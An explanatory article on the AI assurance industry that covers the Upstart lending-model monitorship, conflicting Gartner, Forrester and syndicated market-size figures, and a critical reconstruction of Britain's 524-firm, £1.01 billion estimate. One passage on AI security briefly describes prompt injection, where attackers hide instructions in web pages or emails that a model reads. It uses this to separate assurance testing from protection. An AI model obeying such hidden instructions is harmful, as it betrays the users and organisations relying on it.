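# The size of the AI assurance market, and whether spending on AI safety slows growth

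## What AI assurance is, and what the dispute over growth is about

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an artificial intelligence system deserves trust and telling the people who rely on it. It covers testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, and advising the organisations that build or use them. The word comes from accountancy, where an outside auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors don't have to take the directors' word for them. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the work into three steps: measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a standard or a legal rule, and communicating the result. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published in December 2026 by the British technology trade association techUK, defines the term using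 the same three steps.

Governments and market-research firms publish estimates of the value of AI assurance. The British government valued the UK sector at about £1 billion for 2024. Politicians and economists disagree about whether making AI safer slows economic growth. People use "market", "growth" and "safety" in several senses, so figures that look comparable often measure different things.

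### A lending model on test

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses a machine-learning model to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan or repay it early. The predictions help determine whether to lend and at what interest rate. The model uses some unusual data, including where the applicant studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the Center and a civil rights law organisation agreed on an outside check. Their agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), gave Upstart thirty days to hire Relman Colfax, a Washington law firm, as a neutral monitor.

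The law firm, Relman Colfax, worked with two other companies, Sentrana and BLDS. Its last public report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes their method. They first checked whether any input to the model was standing in for race, sex, age or national origin. Then they compared approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For instance, a lender that approves 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.84. Relman Colfax treated a statistically significant gap with a ratio below 0.90 as reason to look for a model that would narrow the gap and still predict about as well.

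The monitor found no good evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race or sex. It did find an approval gap for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have narrowed it. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, but after more than three years and four public reports, the two sides still hadn't agreed on how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness. Fairer models often predict slightly worse because the modellers tuned the original for prediction alone. The monitor wanted to estimate the range of uncertainty around the original model's performance and accept any alternative whose performance fell within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that the monitor's method would sacrifice too much accuracy for a business that depends on capital from lenders and investors.

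*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, borrows five elements of an assurance engagement from accountancy, and the Upstart case has all of them. The first is that there are three parties: one responsible for the system (Upstart), one that examines it (Relman Colfax and its partners) and one that relies on the result. Those relying on the result included the two advocacy organisations, which had no other way to examine the model, and any lender, regulator or borrower who read the public reports. The second element, the subject matter, was the lending model. The criteria came from US fair lending law and from numerical thresholds such as the 0.90 ratio. The evidence was Upstart's own data and test results, and the conclusion was the monitor's published findings.

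Most clients get a drier, more private report. The *AI Verify Sample Report*, from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that develops AI testing tools, is 71 pages long and covers a single model that predicts loan defaults. It goes through eleven principles, including transparency, explainability and whether the system gives repeatable results.

### Who does the work, and what kind of work it is

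A developer can assure its own system. The CFPB, the American regulator of consumer finance, called on Upstart to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and to send in the results. The organisation that uses a system can also assure it. DSIT gives the example of a waste-collection company that fills in a long questionnaire about the likely effects of a new sorting system before switching it on. Banks have long kept in-house teams to manage the risks of their models. Third-party assurance is done by an organisation that neither built nor uses the system, such as Relman Colfax.

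The case for third-party assurance is that developers and users have commercial interests, which CDEI expected would often make their own assurance insufficient to justify trust. In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), members of the public similarly said they would not trust checks that came only from a profit-seeking developer. But developers have a large advantage because they can see inside their own systems, while an outsider sees what the client chooses to show. The client usually chooses the questions as well, and CDEI warned that firms might commission whatever checks would most help their reputation.

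The work varies as much as its suppliers do. Technical testing puts inputs into a system and measures what comes out. A process audit examines how an organisation built and controls the system, and may involve no testing of the model. Deloitte's *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models* describes a process audit. A financial firm wanted to develop products with a supplier that used a machine-learning model, and the firm's risk committee asked Deloitte to look into the supplier first. Deloitte reviewed where the data came from, how the supplier had developed the model and how the model produced its outputs. The supplier shared all its documentation, but had not documented its processes well. Deloitte's findings informed the firm's decision on the new products, but did not include a formal assurance opinion because the firm had not asked for one.

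Advice is further from the core of assurance, because a consultant who trains staff or helps a company write an AI policy has not examined a system on anyone else's behalf. DSIT's guide says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". Yet DSIT's market research counts consulting, advisory and training services as one of the two main groups of assurance products, with technical tools as the other. Figures for the size of the sector therefore include a good deal of advice.

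Technical testing can examine either a finished application or the foundation model inside it, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Much of the testing is of foundation models. A bank's customer-service chatbot may contain such a model, but it also relies on the bank's data and software, which can fail too. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, because so little testing covered finished applications.

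### Revenue, gross value added and market size

Suppose that ten banks each pay a testing firm £100,000 in a year. The firm's revenue, or turnover, is what its customers pay it in the year: £1 million. To do the work the firm rents computing power for £250,000 and pays a statistics consultancy £150,000. Its gross value added (GVA) is its output minus the goods and services it bought in:

£1,000,000 − £250,000 − £150,000 = £600,000

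Gross value added (GVA) covers a firm's wages and profit and is the firm's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up GVA across the economy and adjusting for taxes and subsidies on products.

Market size means yearly spending on a defined set of products and services, or the yearly revenue of those who sell them. Different definitions give different figures for the same amount of testing. In this example, the market is £1 million if it is defined as what banks pay outside testers. Adding up suppliers' revenues, including the statistics consultancy's, gives £1.15 million because the consultancy's £150,000 is counted twice. If the banks also spend £2 million on their own testers, adding that to the £1 million gives £3 million.

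GVA avoids the double counting, but combining it with the other measures can mislead. Dividing a country's GVA from assurance by a forecast of worldwide revenue understates the country's share (by 40%, if every firm were like the one above). DSIT's 2024 report uses several measures. It gives the British sector's size as £1.01 billion without naming the measure in one place, calls that figure GVA in another, and then describes a gap between the sector's turnover and what customers might be willing to spend. Journalists sometimes misstate what a figure covers. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* presents a government projection of £18.8 billion for AI assurance in 2035 as one for the whole AI market.

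### What is supposed to grow

"Growth" in a claim like "assurance supports growth" can mean growth of the assurance sector itself. This is the easiest kind of growth to show and the least informative about the wider economy. If a bank closes a testing team that cost £100,000 and pays an outside firm £100,000 for the same people to do the same work, the assurance sector grows but GDP does not.

Growth can also mean faster adoption of AI. The argument is that assurance helps people judge which systems to trust. CDEI pointed out that people can trust a system that does not deserve it or leave a sound one unused. In the second case, they lose the benefit the system would have brought. If a credible test persuades a hesitant bank to use a good model, the gain may be far larger than the tester's fee, and none of it will appear in the assurance sector's accounts.

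Growth can also mean higher GDP, which is what most economists have in mind. More adoption should raise GDP if the systems make people more productive, but a bank may also adopt a model that does no better than the one it replaces. A claim about the level of GDP also differs from a claim about its growth rate. A one-off gain of 1% leaves GDP 1% higher after fifty years, while an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth each year leaves it about 1% higher after ten years and about 5% higher after fifty.

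### Buying assurance, obeying rules and spending on safety

People in this debate tend to conflate three activities, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others. The first is buying assurance. Deloitte's client did this although no regulation required it, because its risk committee wanted to know more before approving a deal.

Complying with a safety requirement is different from buying assurance. A safety requirement is a legal duty on those who build or use AI to test, document, limit or delay a system. A company may meet it by hiring an assurance firm, so that the company's cost is the firm's revenue, or by having its own engineers write the documents, which adds nothing to the assurance market. A duty to hold back a product for two months produces no revenue for anyone, though the delay can still be expensive.

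The third is safety spending by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Safety spending means the money, staff, computing power or time used to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether or not the law requires it. At a frontier developer, this might be researchers' salaries, or computing power that could have gone into training a stronger model.

The categories overlap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, treat firms that evaluate frontier models as part of the assurance industry, so a developer that hires one is both buying assurance and spending on safety. They also point out that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models before release, has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. A developer that cooperates does so voluntarily, giving up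 staff time and perhaps some speed without necessarily buying anything.

### Three views of safety and growth

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that assurance is a promising industry and that it also helps the rest of the economy adopt AI. The government has kept this position through a change of prime minister. In June 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that people need to be able to trust AI if they are to benefit from it, and that assurance would be a "massive part" of putting it to work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) extends the argument to security spending, saying that managing the risks gives investors confidence and speeds adoption. The CBI, a British business lobby, likewise expects firms to adopt AI faster when they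 are confident that it is safe.

Officials in the US administration and some industry groups see safety rules mainly as slowing growth. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. People who take this view often add that a country that slows its own developers gives the lead to its rivals, above all China. They object to legal duties and the delays that come with them, not really to voluntary spending, such as a bank choosing to pay for a bias test.

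Some growth economists accept that spending on AI safety slows growth but think it is still worthwhile. They are concerned with harms much larger than an unfair loan decision, up to human extinction, and they ask how much income a society should give up to make such a disaster less likely. Charles Jones of Stanford University concluded in a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that under a wide range of assumptions a society should spend far more than anyone does now.

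## Choosing what counts as the market

Gartner, an American company that sells research on technology markets, published four figures in 2026 that a reader could take for the size of the AI assurance market that year. They range from $275 million to $51.3 billion, which is 187 times as much.

Most of that gap comes from decisions about what to include, and little from disagreement about how much customers spend on any one product. The producer of an estimate has to make these decisions before collecting data, and anyone using the estimate has to find out what was included. Six of these decisions matter most.

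### The boundary choices

The size of the market depends on whether it includes services as well as software. Global Market Insights' *AI Governance Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) splits a 2025 total of $839.2 million into $618.2 million of software and $221.0 million of services, so excluding services would reduce the total by about a quarter. In GII's *Global Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management Market*, services make up a little over 40% of the $2.5 billion total for 2024, a share calculated from the published growth rates.

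The choice matters more for assurance than those shares suggest. Relman Colfax's monitoring of Upstart and Deloitte's review of a supplier were both services, so a software-only market excludes them, but it includes a program that lists a company's AI systems. A figure for assurance has to include services, though not every service that market researchers count. For example, Global Market Insights puts assessment in the same segment as integration, which is largely getting software to run.

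AI security overlaps only partly with assurance. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that a model will read, which is called prompt injection. Testing whether a chatbot follows such instructions is assurance, because the test measures whether the system deserves trust, but a filter that blocks the attack as it happens is protection. Many products do both and few suppliers publish the split, so an estimator may have to give one total with security products and one without.

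AI used for security doesn't belong in the market. Antivirus software that uses machine learning to spot an intruder protects a laptop, but it doesn't assess whether an AI system is trustworthy. Market estimates still include such software. GII's description of its market mentions companies adopting AI to detect threats and fraud, alongside explainable models and bias. It also mentions vehicle inspection, video generators and writing assistants, so a buyer can't easily tell what the $2.5 billion covers.

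Most commercial figures leave out work that companies do in-house. Global Market Insights adds up the revenue of software vendors and service providers, so its figure excludes a bank's own model-testing team. In the example of the ten banks, that team's £2 million was twice what the banks paid outsiders. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI Governance Vendor Report* (2026) treats outside vendors as only one of the many groups that carry out AI governance. An investor who wants to know what a start-up could sell this year can reasonably ignore in-house work, but a government that wants to know how much checking goes on will need data on staff and wages as well as sales.

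Developers' alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, raises a similar problem. It makes a system safer but doesn't necessarily give outsiders evidence of how safe it is, so under the definition used here it counts as safety spending, not assurance. But a developer that tests its own model before release and publishes the results is doing assurance, perhaps with the same staff. Anyone estimating the market's size has to divide that team's time between the two categories or state which one they put the whole team in.

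The last choice is whether to measure spending, revenue or gross value added (GVA). Gartner and Forrester forecast spending, and most syndicated reports (standard reports that a publisher sells to many customers) forecast revenue. Spending and revenue should be close if they cover the same products, and GVA will be lower than either. The British government's £1.01 billion for 2024 covers a single country and still exceeds the $615 million that Global Market Insights gives for the world in that year. Differences in currency and measure don't explain that gap; the two estimates define the market differently.

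### Gartner's four figures for 2026

In January, Gartner (2026) forecast $51.3 billion of worldwide spending on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025. The figure is one line in a table of all AI spending. Gartner (2026) repeated it in May, but didn't define "AI cybersecurity" either time.

The explanation is in forecasts that Gartner sells to clients. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth* reports some of their contents. Gartner divides AI cybersecurity into "AI-amplified security", meaning security products with AI built in, and "securing AI", meaning the protection of AI systems themselves. The blog gives $48.5 billion for AI-amplified security in 2026 and $81.2 billion in 2027. Adding Gartner's public figures for securing AI gives:

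2026: $48.5 billion + $2.8 billion = $51.3 billion

2027: $81.2 billion + $4.8 billion = $86.0 billion

Both sums match the January table. So about 94% of the $51.3 billion is spending on firewalls, identity checks, laptop protection and similar products, which has nothing to do with whether an AI system is trustworthy. Much of it also isn't new spending, because Gartner counts AI-amplified security as part of the ordinary information security market. Gartner puts that market at $248.9 billion for 2026 and warns clients not to add the two figures together.

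The $2.8 billion comes from August, when Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would grow from $2,835 million in 2026 to $4,783 million in 2027. This market consists of tools that protect AI models, applications and their use inside a company, as Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, explains, and it excludes security products that merely use AI. Gartner breaks down the 2026 figure as follows:

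| Segment of "securing AI" | 2026 spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | 18% |
| AI usage control | $433 million | 15% |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | 10% |
| AI gateways | $251 million | 9% |
| Other | $1,368 million | 48% |

The release describes the market as software and platforms, so it excludes audits and advice. It doesn't define the segments, but usage control usually means limiting which AI tools employees can use and what data they can enter, and a gateway usually sits between a company's software and the models it calls, where it can filter and record traffic. Neither is mainly assurance. Application security could include a lot of testing or almost none. The largest segment, "other", makes up nearly half the market, and an outsider can't tell how much of it is assurance.

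AI governance platforms look closest to assurance. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026) lists features that buyers should look for, including a central inventory of AI systems, tools for mapping how a system uses data, and the collection of evidence for auditors and regulators. It also lists automatic enforcement of a company's policies while a system runs, which is control rather than assurance. The $275 million therefore includes some spending that isn't assurance and excludes every audit by a law or accountancy firm, so the assurance market could be larger or smaller than that.

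In its February release, Gartner forecast $492 million of spending on "AI governance" in 2026, rising to more than $1 billion by 2030. The headline refers to AI governance platforms, the name Gartner also gave the $275 million segment in August. If both figures cover the same products, Gartner cut its estimate by 44% while reporting that demand was surging. Even the August forecast for 2027, $462 million, is below the February figure for 2026.

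No combination of the five August segments adds up to $492 million. The February figure may include services, or governance software that Gartner's security analysts file under "other". Or it may cover "AI data governance" instead. IT-Online, a South African news site that reprinted the release, and an article by Pieter Werner on the website Rocking Robots both use that phrase where Gartner's page has "AI governance". Two outlets are unlikely to have made the same slip separately, so an earlier version of the release probably used those words. Data governance, the control of what data a company holds and who may use it, is a different business from checking models. It isn't clear from the published releases which explanation is right.

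The figure for 2030 is no clearer. The February release uses $1 billion both for spending on AI governance and for "total compliance spend" caused by AI regulation. Those would be equal only if companies complied solely by buying governance products, without spending anything on lawyers or staff time. Gartner's July forecast for clients has a separate line for "AI observability and governance", which reaches $3.9 billion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast*. Observability means monitoring a system in use, so this line is presumably broader, but it is unclear by how much.

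Taking AI-amplified security out of the January figure divides it by 18. Counting only governance platforms in what remains divides it by another 10. Those two choices account for the whole 187-fold range, but they don't explain the $492 million figure, which falls within it.

Changing what a market includes can also change its growth rate. In June, Gartner began counting securing AI as part of "other security software", a category in its information security forecast. With that addition, the category's forecast growth to 2030 rose from 5.1% to 18.5% a year, according to Software Strategies Blog. A company selling an older product in the category could quote the higher rate even if it had gained no customers.

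### Forrester and the syndicated reports

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, estimates a far larger market for governance software. Its *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion of spending on off-the-shelf products in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. Annual growth of 30% implies about $3.3 billion in 2024 and $5.5 billion in 2026, eleven times Gartner's February figure for 2026.

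The two firms also disagree about the size of the whole AI software market. If Forrester's $15.8 billion for governance is 7% of that market, Forrester expects the total to be about $226 billion in 2030, while Gartner expects $1.21 trillion. Part of the gap may come from the age of the forecasts, because Forrester's starts from 2024 and Gartner has raised its own AI forecasts since then. But Forrester forecasts a much smaller AI software market than Gartner and a much larger governance market, so it must be defining governance more broadly or measuring the same products very differently.

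"Off-the-shelf" rules out custom software and, apparently, services. Forrester's public summary doesn't define the market any further, and the full definition is in a report for clients. In a separate post, Forrester defines responsible AI solutions as software that makes AI systems "explainable, accountable, and trustworthy", and complains that vendors label many different products "AI governance". Its 2025 criteria for comparing governance vendors, as summarised by Spotlight AR, required products to support privacy and security as well as responsible AI and legal compliance. If the forecast uses a similar boundary, it is closer to Gartner's "securing AI" category than to its governance platforms category. The 2030 forecasts are consistent with this, at $15.8 billion for Forrester and $16.4 billion for Gartner's securing AI, though the match could be chance.

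The syndicated reports on "AI governance" differ nearly fourfold in their estimates for 2025, even though most of them cover software and services under the same name. Grand View Research's *AI Governance Market Size, Share & Trend Analysis Report* gives $308 million, Global Market Insights gives $839 million, and 360iResearch's *AI Governance Market by Component, Governance Layers, Organization Size, Deployment, End-Use* gives $1.19 billion. Some of the difference may still come from how the publishers define the market. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025), which puts 2024 at $891 million, includes data privacy tools and software for running models in production. The rest must come from how the publishers count, which readers can't check without buying the reports. Grand View Research's report, which contains its chapter on methodology and scope, costs at least $4,950, and 360iResearch's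 costs at least $3,939.

Large revisions suggest that these numbers aren't very firm. Global Market Insights' *AI Governance Market Size* (2025) put the market at $197.9 million in 2024, but the September 2026 edition, which has the same report number, puts it at $615.3 million for the same year. Someone who took 2024 from the old edition and 2025 from the new one would calculate growth of 324%, compared with 36% within the new edition. A second listing of 360iResearch's *AI Governance Market*, with the same product code, lowers the 2025 figure from $1.19 billion to $664 million but raises the annual growth rate from 8% to 19%, so the 2032 forecasts are similar, at $2.0 billion and $2.2 billion. The figure for a past year shouldn't change that much unless the publisher changed the definition or started with poor data, and neither publisher's page explains the change.

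The publishers sell this research, and more people buy it when the market looks large and fast-growing. Vendors also benefit from this impression. Credo AI sells governance software, and its promotional page *AI Governance Has Become a Board-Level Priority* cites Gartner's $1 billion forecast. Few people in the business therefore have a reason to question a high number. That doesn't make the estimates wrong, and Gartner's governance figures are among the lowest.

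| Source | Scope | Year | Unit | Figure | Who sells or gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, January 2026 | "AI cybersecurity": AI used for security, plus security of AI | 2026 | Spending | $51.3 billion | Gartner; security vendors |
| Gartner, August 2026 | "Securing AI": software only | 2026; 2027 | Spending | $2.8 billion; $4.8 billion | Gartner; AI security start-ups |
| Gartner, February 2026 | "AI governance": boundary not given | 2026 | Spending | $492 million | Gartner; governance vendors such as Credo AI |
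| Gartner, August 2026 | AI governance platforms: software only | 2026 | Spending | $275 million | Gartner; governance vendors |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | 2030 | Spending | $15.8 billion | Forrester; governance vendors |
| GII | AI trust, risk and security: software and services | 2024 | Sales | $2.5 billion | GII; consultancies and security vendors |
| Global Market Insights, 2026 edition | AI governance: software and services | 2025; 2026 | Vendor revenue | $839 million; $1.11 billion | The publisher; vendors |
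| MarketsandMarkets | AI governance, with privacy tools and software for running models | 2024 | Revenue | $891 million | The publisher; vendors |
| Grand View Research | AI governance: software and services | 2025 | Revenue | $308 million | The publisher; vendors |
| 360iResearch, first listing | AI governance: software and services | 2025 | Not stated | $1.19 billion | The publisher; vendors |
| 360iResearch, second listing | As above | 2025 | Not stated | $664 million | The publisher; vendors |

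None of these figures is an estimate of AI assurance as defined here. Juniper Ventures, an investor in AI safety start-ups, gives a figure of $276 billion for 2030, but it can't be compared with the others until someone has adjusted them to cover the same market.

### Checks before comparing two figures

1. Confirm the year against a table. A Gartner note for clients gave both $49 billion and $81 billion as the 2026 figure for AI-amplified security, and Software Strategies Blog found from the note's own table that $81 billion belonged to 2027. The blog itself elsewhere dates the $49 billion to 2025, when Gartner's entire AI cybersecurity line was only $25.9 billion.
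2. Take all the years in a growth calculation from one edition of one report.
3. Check the currency, the unit and the number of zeros. The Chinese text on 360iResearch's second listing puts the 2032 market at about $22 trillion, ten thousand times the figure in the English text.
4. Write down which products and services are in, whether in-house work is in, and how much of the total is "other". If AI used for security is in, take it out or don't use the figure.
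5. Look for overlap before adding figures together. Gartner's total for AI spending counts a chip when a server maker buys it and again inside the finished server.
6. Recompute the growth rate and any share of a larger market. The arithmetic may be right and still expose a difference in scope, as Forrester's 7% does.

Global Market Insights puts the 2026 market for "AI governance" at $1.11 billion, and Gartner puts it at $492 million. Both figures are in the same currency, and neither is GVA. Services made up 26% of Global Market Insights' total in 2025. Removing the same share for 2026 leaves about $820 million of software, which cuts the gap from 2.3 times to 1.7 times if Gartner's figure is for software only. Against Gartner's August figure of $275 million, which certainly is software only, the gap is three times. Gartner may be counting fewer products or vendors, or one of the figures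 could be a mistake. An analyst who has to publish a number from these sources should give the range from $275 million to $820 million and call it governance software, rather than give an average, which wouldn't match any market that has been defined.

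## Counting suppliers: how Britain reached 524 firms and £1.01 billion

The British government's estimate is easier to check than the commercial ones because it builds its total from a count of companies. DSIT hired Frontier Economics to estimate the market's size, assess its future growth and suggest policies, according to the consultancy's *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz completed the study, *Economic Assessment of the AI Assurance Market*, in May 2024, and DSIT published it that November as an annex to its own report.

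The study put the sector at 524 firms, 12,572 workers and £1.01 billion of GVA. DSIT's main report doesn't explain how the consultants found the firms, how much of a mixed business they counted as assurance, or how they got from a list of firms to jobs and GVA. The annex may cover those steps and is worth checking before reusing the totals. Arithmetic and related government studies can also help in interpreting them.

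According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website, the contract was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. That is about £305 for each of the 524 firms, and the money also had to pay for a forecast and a comparison with other countries, so the consultants can't have examined each supplier closely. The UK government's 2025 roadmap calls £1.01 billion the sector's GVA "in 2024", but the accounts that companies had filed by March 2024 would mostly have covered 2022 or 2023.

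### Finding the firms

Statisticians usually measure an industry through its Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code, a label for the kind of business a company does. AI has no SIC code, so a firm that tests lending models could be classified under software, management consultancy or legal services. Other new technologies have the same problem. According to the UK government's *Digital and technologies economic statistics technical report* (2026), its latest figures for the digital sector start from a list of 107,082 individual companies rather than from SIC codes.

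Researchers usually build such a list by having software read company websites. Frontier Economics (2021) worked with glass.ai, a company that makes this software, on a study of data assurance for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit. Data assurance is the business of checking that data and the processes behind it are sound. ODI's *Data assurance market* describes a search of more than two million British business websites, together with news, social media and records from Companies House, the official company register.

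A search like this can find a two-person firm that no trade association knows about. But it relies on each firm's own description of its services, as Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* points out, and a consultancy can easily add "responsible AI" to its website. The results also depend on the keywords. Managers in financial services told DSIT's researchers that they preferred the terms "risk management" and "governance" to "AI assurance". A search for "AI assurance" alone would therefore miss some firms that sell to banks, but adding "governance" would bring in many firms that don't sell AI assurance.

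DSIT's main report doesn't mention whether the 2024 study used a web search. The closest published method is in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), which Perspective Economics, glass.ai, Ipsos and two academics produced. According to its methodological appendix, they began with a long list of 3,421 companies. They agreed on 217 keywords and categories, partly in workshops, and used language models to sort the companies. That left 3,170, only 7% fewer, so the initial search largely determined the result. They then added figures from company accounts and commercial databases, checked the important ones by hand, and surveyed 250 companies.

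The same consultancy can get very different counts if the definition changes. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 firms in Britain that sell security for AI systems, 14 of them specialists. According to Computer Weekly, the consultancy's 2024 study of the AI sector found 1,265 companies that do "AI security", 19 times as many. The larger figure probably includes companies that use AI to secure other things, the same mixture that inflated Gartner's $51.3 billion.

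### Sorting them into groups

Frontier's four groups add up exactly to 524:

| Group | Firms | GVA | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | £0.36 billion | 96% of the total, together with AI developers |
| AI developers | 225 | Not given separately | See above |
| Diversified firms | 182 | Not given separately | 4%, together with in-house adopters |
| In-house adopters | 33 | Not given separately | See above |
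| Total | 524 | £1.01 billion | 12,572 |

A specialised company provides assurance as part of its core offering, while a diversified firm, such as Deloitte, provides it alongside other business. Telling them apart takes judgement. For instance, London Business News' *Britain's AI investment boom is creating winners* describes AI Score, a London start-up whose software helps organisations monitor their use of AI and spot compliance risks. One researcher could reasonably call it a specialised assurance company and another a software developer. For the 2023 sector study, researchers also read company descriptions, because they decided that neither revenue nor staff numbers could settle such cases alone. A company with a large AI team may still make most of its money elsewhere.

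The inclusion of 33 in-house adopters is harder to explain. Presumably these companies use AI and check it themselves, so they sell no assurance. DSIT left universities, charities and research organisations out of the count because they don't provide commercial services, and in-house teams would be excluded for the same reason. If DSIT meant to include in-house work, 33 is far too few for a country whose banks have checked their own models for years. The 2023 sector study left out companies that only adopt AI, partly to avoid double counting.

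### Assigning part of a firm to assurance

Once a diversified firm is on the list, the estimator has to decide how much of it to count. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of QinetiQ, a British defence company that runs tests for the Ministry of Defence at 16 sites. The ministry values the arrangement at £1.5 billion and credits it with securing 1,200 jobs. Some of the work involves AI, including a flight in which a piloted aircraft teamed up with an autonomous one. Counting all 1,200 jobs as AI assurance would add almost a tenth to Frontier's total, while counting only the people who test AI might add a few dozen jobs.

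Frontier can't have counted everyone at every firm. DSIT reports that 60% of suppliers are small or medium-sized, meaning that they have fewer than 250 employees. If the other 40% are large, that makes about 210 firms with at least 250 employees each:

210 × 250 = 52,500

That is more than four times the 12,572 workers in the estimate, so the consultants must have assigned only part of the large firms' staff to assurance. The rule they used is probably the most important detail missing from DSIT's main report.

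The rule seems to have attributed very few workers to diversified firms. They and the in-house adopters make up 215 of the 524 firms but account for only about 500 workers, an average of 2.3 each. That is plausible for a law firm with a couple of lawyers who review algorithms, but it looks low for the big accountancy firms. Either way, the number of firms is a poor guide to the amount of work, because leaving out both groups would cut the count by 41% but the workforce by only 4%.

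### From workers to gross value added

A firm's accounts show the wages and profit that make up its GVA. If a start-up pays ten people £60,000 each and makes an operating loss of £400,000, its GVA is £200,000, or £20,000 per worker. A loss of more than £600,000 would make its GVA negative. When accounts are missing, as they often are for small firms, researchers can estimate GVA by multiplying the number of workers by the typical GVA per worker in a similar industry.

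Frontier's totals give:

£1.01 billion ÷ 12,572 = about £80,300 per worker

This figure is believable. The AI sector produced about £74,000 per worker in 2022 and £90,000 in 2023. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts cyber security higher, at £131,200, compared with £116,200 a year earlier. But if Frontier calculated GVA by multiplying jobs by an industry average, the result would look reasonable whether or not the number of jobs was right.

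The figure for specialised companies looks less plausible. Their £0.36 billion comes to £4.3 million per firm, or 53 workers each at £80,300 per worker, although DSIT describes these companies as mainly microbusinesses (fewer than ten employees) and other small or medium-sized firms. The average could still be right if a few firms are much larger than the rest. If half of the 84 had five workers each, for example, the other half would need about 100 each.

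The 2023 sector study adds to the doubt, because it found that large AI companies produced 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue and medium-sized ones only 20p. Small and micro companies had negative GVA because they were spending heavily on research before they had much to sell. Assurance firms may do better, since consultants can charge for their time from the first month. Still, even at the large companies' ratio, £0.36 billion of GVA would require £600 million of revenue, or £7.1 million per firm. At the medium-sized ratio, it would require three times as much.

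The totals also allow a rough estimate of third-party assurance. If the 500 or so workers at diversified firms and in-house adopters each produce the average £80,300, they contribute about £40 million. Adding the specialised companies brings this to £400 million, which leaves about £610 million for AI developers. Some developers sell testing tools to other companies, but much of their assurance work is probably on their own systems. The roadmap also describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. For a start-up hoping to sell independent audits, £400 million is therefore a more relevant figure than £1.01 billion, though it also includes advice.

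### Could a fifth of AI jobs be in assurance?

Government studies of the whole AI sector provide an outside check on the figure of 12,572 workers. The report published in 2023 covered 2022, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* and *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* covered the next two years.

| Year | AI jobs | AI sector GVA | Assurance estimate as share of jobs | As share of GVA |
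|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50,040 | £3.7 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 2023 | 64,539 | £5.8 billion | 19% | 17% |
| 2024 | 86,139 | £11.8 billion | 15% | 9% |

Jobs are a better basis for comparison than GVA, which can jump when companies make smaller losses, even if they do about the same amount of work. The GVA of dedicated AI companies, those whose main business is AI, almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, while their revenue rose by only 9%. Frontier finished its work in early 2024, so its figures should be compared with those for 2022 and 2023. On that basis, between a fifth and a quarter of Britain's AI jobs would be in assurance.

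The AI sector studies exclude adopters, so they might miss a law firm that audits algorithms. This makes little difference to the comparison, because 96% of the assurance workers are at specialised companies and AI developers, most of which should be in the AI sector. Without the other 4%, assurance is still 19% of the 2023 jobs.

The better defence of Frontier's jobs figure is that engineers spend much of their time testing, but this doesn't fit the number of firms Frontier counted. Engineers could plausibly spend a fifth of their working week checking whether a model does what it should. If they did so at every AI company in Britain, the total for 2023 would be about 12,900 full-time jobs, very close to Frontier's figure. But the sector had about 3,700 companies that year, while Frontier's two main groups contain a total of 309 firms. Those firms would have an average of 39 assurance workers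 each, while the average AI company had only 17 AI workers of any kind.

A few very large developers could raise the average that much. Google DeepMind, Amazon, IBM and Meta are among the biggest employers in the AI sector, and Frontier may have counted a share of their engineers. It may also have counted some people who spend only part of their time on assurance. In either case, 12,572 is probably too high an estimate of the number of people in Britain whose job is to assure AI systems. It would be more believable as a rough measure of all the testing, advice and checking at the 524 firms.

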